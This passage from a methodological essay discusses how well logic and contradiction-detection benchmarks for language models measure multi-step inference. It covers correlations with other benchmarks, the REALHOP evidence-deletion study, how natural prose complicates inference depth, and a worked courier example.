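*LogiConBench* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.79 between its tasks and other benchmarks across 14 models, but those benchmarks test coding, competition mathematics, long documents and the use of software tools rather than contradictions in documents. The models differ so widely in general ability that almost any demanding test would rank them in a similar order. Their scores on the mathematics benchmark range from 3% for Mixtral to 92% for GPT-5. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.65 is also compatible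 with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

A more informative study would compare models of similar general ability, or adjust for ability statistically. It would also need to use the same task on the test set and on natural text. A person checking a contract wants the model to flag conflicts without being asked, and the tax cases in the first section show that this can be much harder for a model than answering a direct question about consistency.

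The natural documents also need an audit. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined three standard datasets of questions meant to require facts from several passages. For each question a model answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one of the annotated steps and asked again. A model that needed every step would have failed each time, but the models failed in only 17–27% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. Deleting a similar amount of background text barely affected accuracy. When a model still answered correctly after the deletion, it may have remembered the answer, found the same information elsewhere or used a superficial cue.

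Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 of the questions, replacing the people and works with invented ones and adding complete chains of facts that led to wrong answers. For example, one chain goes through a manuscript by a man's son and another through a manuscript by his nephew, so a correct answer depends on distinguishing the two relationships. Deleting one step now caused a failure 94.4% of the time. The accuracy gap among the three models grew from 2.6 points on the original questions to 15.0 points on the rebuilt ones.

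These were questions with short answers rather than contradictions, but models might also find contradictions in natural documents without following the intended steps. If so, scores on those documents would obscure differences in multi-step inference, and a depth test could measure a real ability without predicting those scores.

### What ordinary prose adds

Most obviously, natural text adds a need for unstated knowledge. In one of the problems that Llama 3.1 solved only after training on FLD×2, the premise describes a church choir singing at a church, the hypothesis is that a choir is singing at a baseball game, and the label is "contradiction". Morishita and colleagues explain that solving it requires knowing where people play baseball and that nobody can be in two places at once.

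The label is also correct only if both sentences are about the same choir at the same time. Neither sentence states this, and a different choir could be singing at a baseball game. Deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing is called co-reference resolution. In a generated rule base, "Ana" always means the same person, so the problem doesn't arise. In a long document, a model may have to work out that "the 34-year-old", "the driver" and "Ms Duarte" refer to the same person before it can apply any rule.

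General statements in prose usually allow exceptions. The bird puzzle lists every exception and treats all other birds as normal, but a newspaper report that couriers have licences leaves readers to infer the exceptions. Other statements are vague, such as Clark and colleagues' example "It often rains in Seattle in winter", which doesn't contradict a dry day in January. Ten dry winters might contradict it, but no number of inference steps can establish where the limit is.

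Word meanings can help or mislead a model. In RuleTaker, "blue" and "green" are independent, so an object can be both. Sileo points out that LogicNLI treats even "ugly" and "ugliest" as unrelated. If the premises include "Bo is the ugliest", a reader would reject "Bo is not ugly", but the dataset could label it neutral. Sileo avoided this problem by asking GPT-4 for 150 descriptions that neither imply nor exclude one another, then removing the errors.

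Invented words remove such interference, but they also make the text less natural. Clark and colleagues replaced every word in their training and test problems with a random one, always using the same replacement for the same word. This preserved the logical structure but lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 83.3%, so the model's knowledge of normal English had been helping it. Models also seem to do better when the content fits what people know about the world. Han and colleagues mention an earlier study of 48 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises, in which models did much better on such content.

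### Ana's item as a news story

All of this affects depth. The following passage is based on Ana's four premises:

> Ana Duarte has carried parcels across the old town since 2019. The city licenses its couriers, and accident cover comes with the licence. Anyone with that cover must pay the new road levy, the council said on Tuesday.

The hypothesis is "Duarte is exempt from the road levy". The contradiction has a depth of 3 in the original item, but its depth in the passage depends on what information the reader adds.

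| How the reader treats the passage | Derivation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| "Carried parcels" means "is a courier", and "must pay" means "is not exempt" | courier, licensed, insured, not exempt | 3 |
| Both of these are separate inferences | carries parcels, courier, licensed, insured, must pay, not exempt | 5 |
| As in the first row, but the reader also knows that couriers have accident cover | courier, insured, not exempt | 2 |
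| Some couriers may work without a licence | the chain stops at "courier" | none |

All four readings are reasonable, and the last one changes the label to neutral. A reader might also wonder whether "its couriers" means only couriers the city employs, or whether the council changed the levy after Tuesday.

Depth is a single number only once the rules are fixed, and the passage doesn't fix them. When the text omits a necessary link, as in the defused rockets example, depth depends on how the reader fills the gap.

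Designers can still use such passages if they choose the background rules in advance and publish them with the item. The prover can then calculate a depth from the complete set, and designers can record separately how many rules in the proof were missing from the text. Several people who haven't seen the intended proof should also label the passage. If they disagree about whether it contradicts the hypothesis, designers should rewrite or discard it.

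The deletion test has to change too. If the designer removes the words "and accident cover comes with the licence", a prover using only the remaining text and the published rules will no longer find a contradiction. A model may still answer "contradiction" if it has learned that couriers usually have accident cover. Running the test on models as well would reveal this, and replacing couriers and accident cover with an invented trade and certificate would make the missing link much harder to guess.
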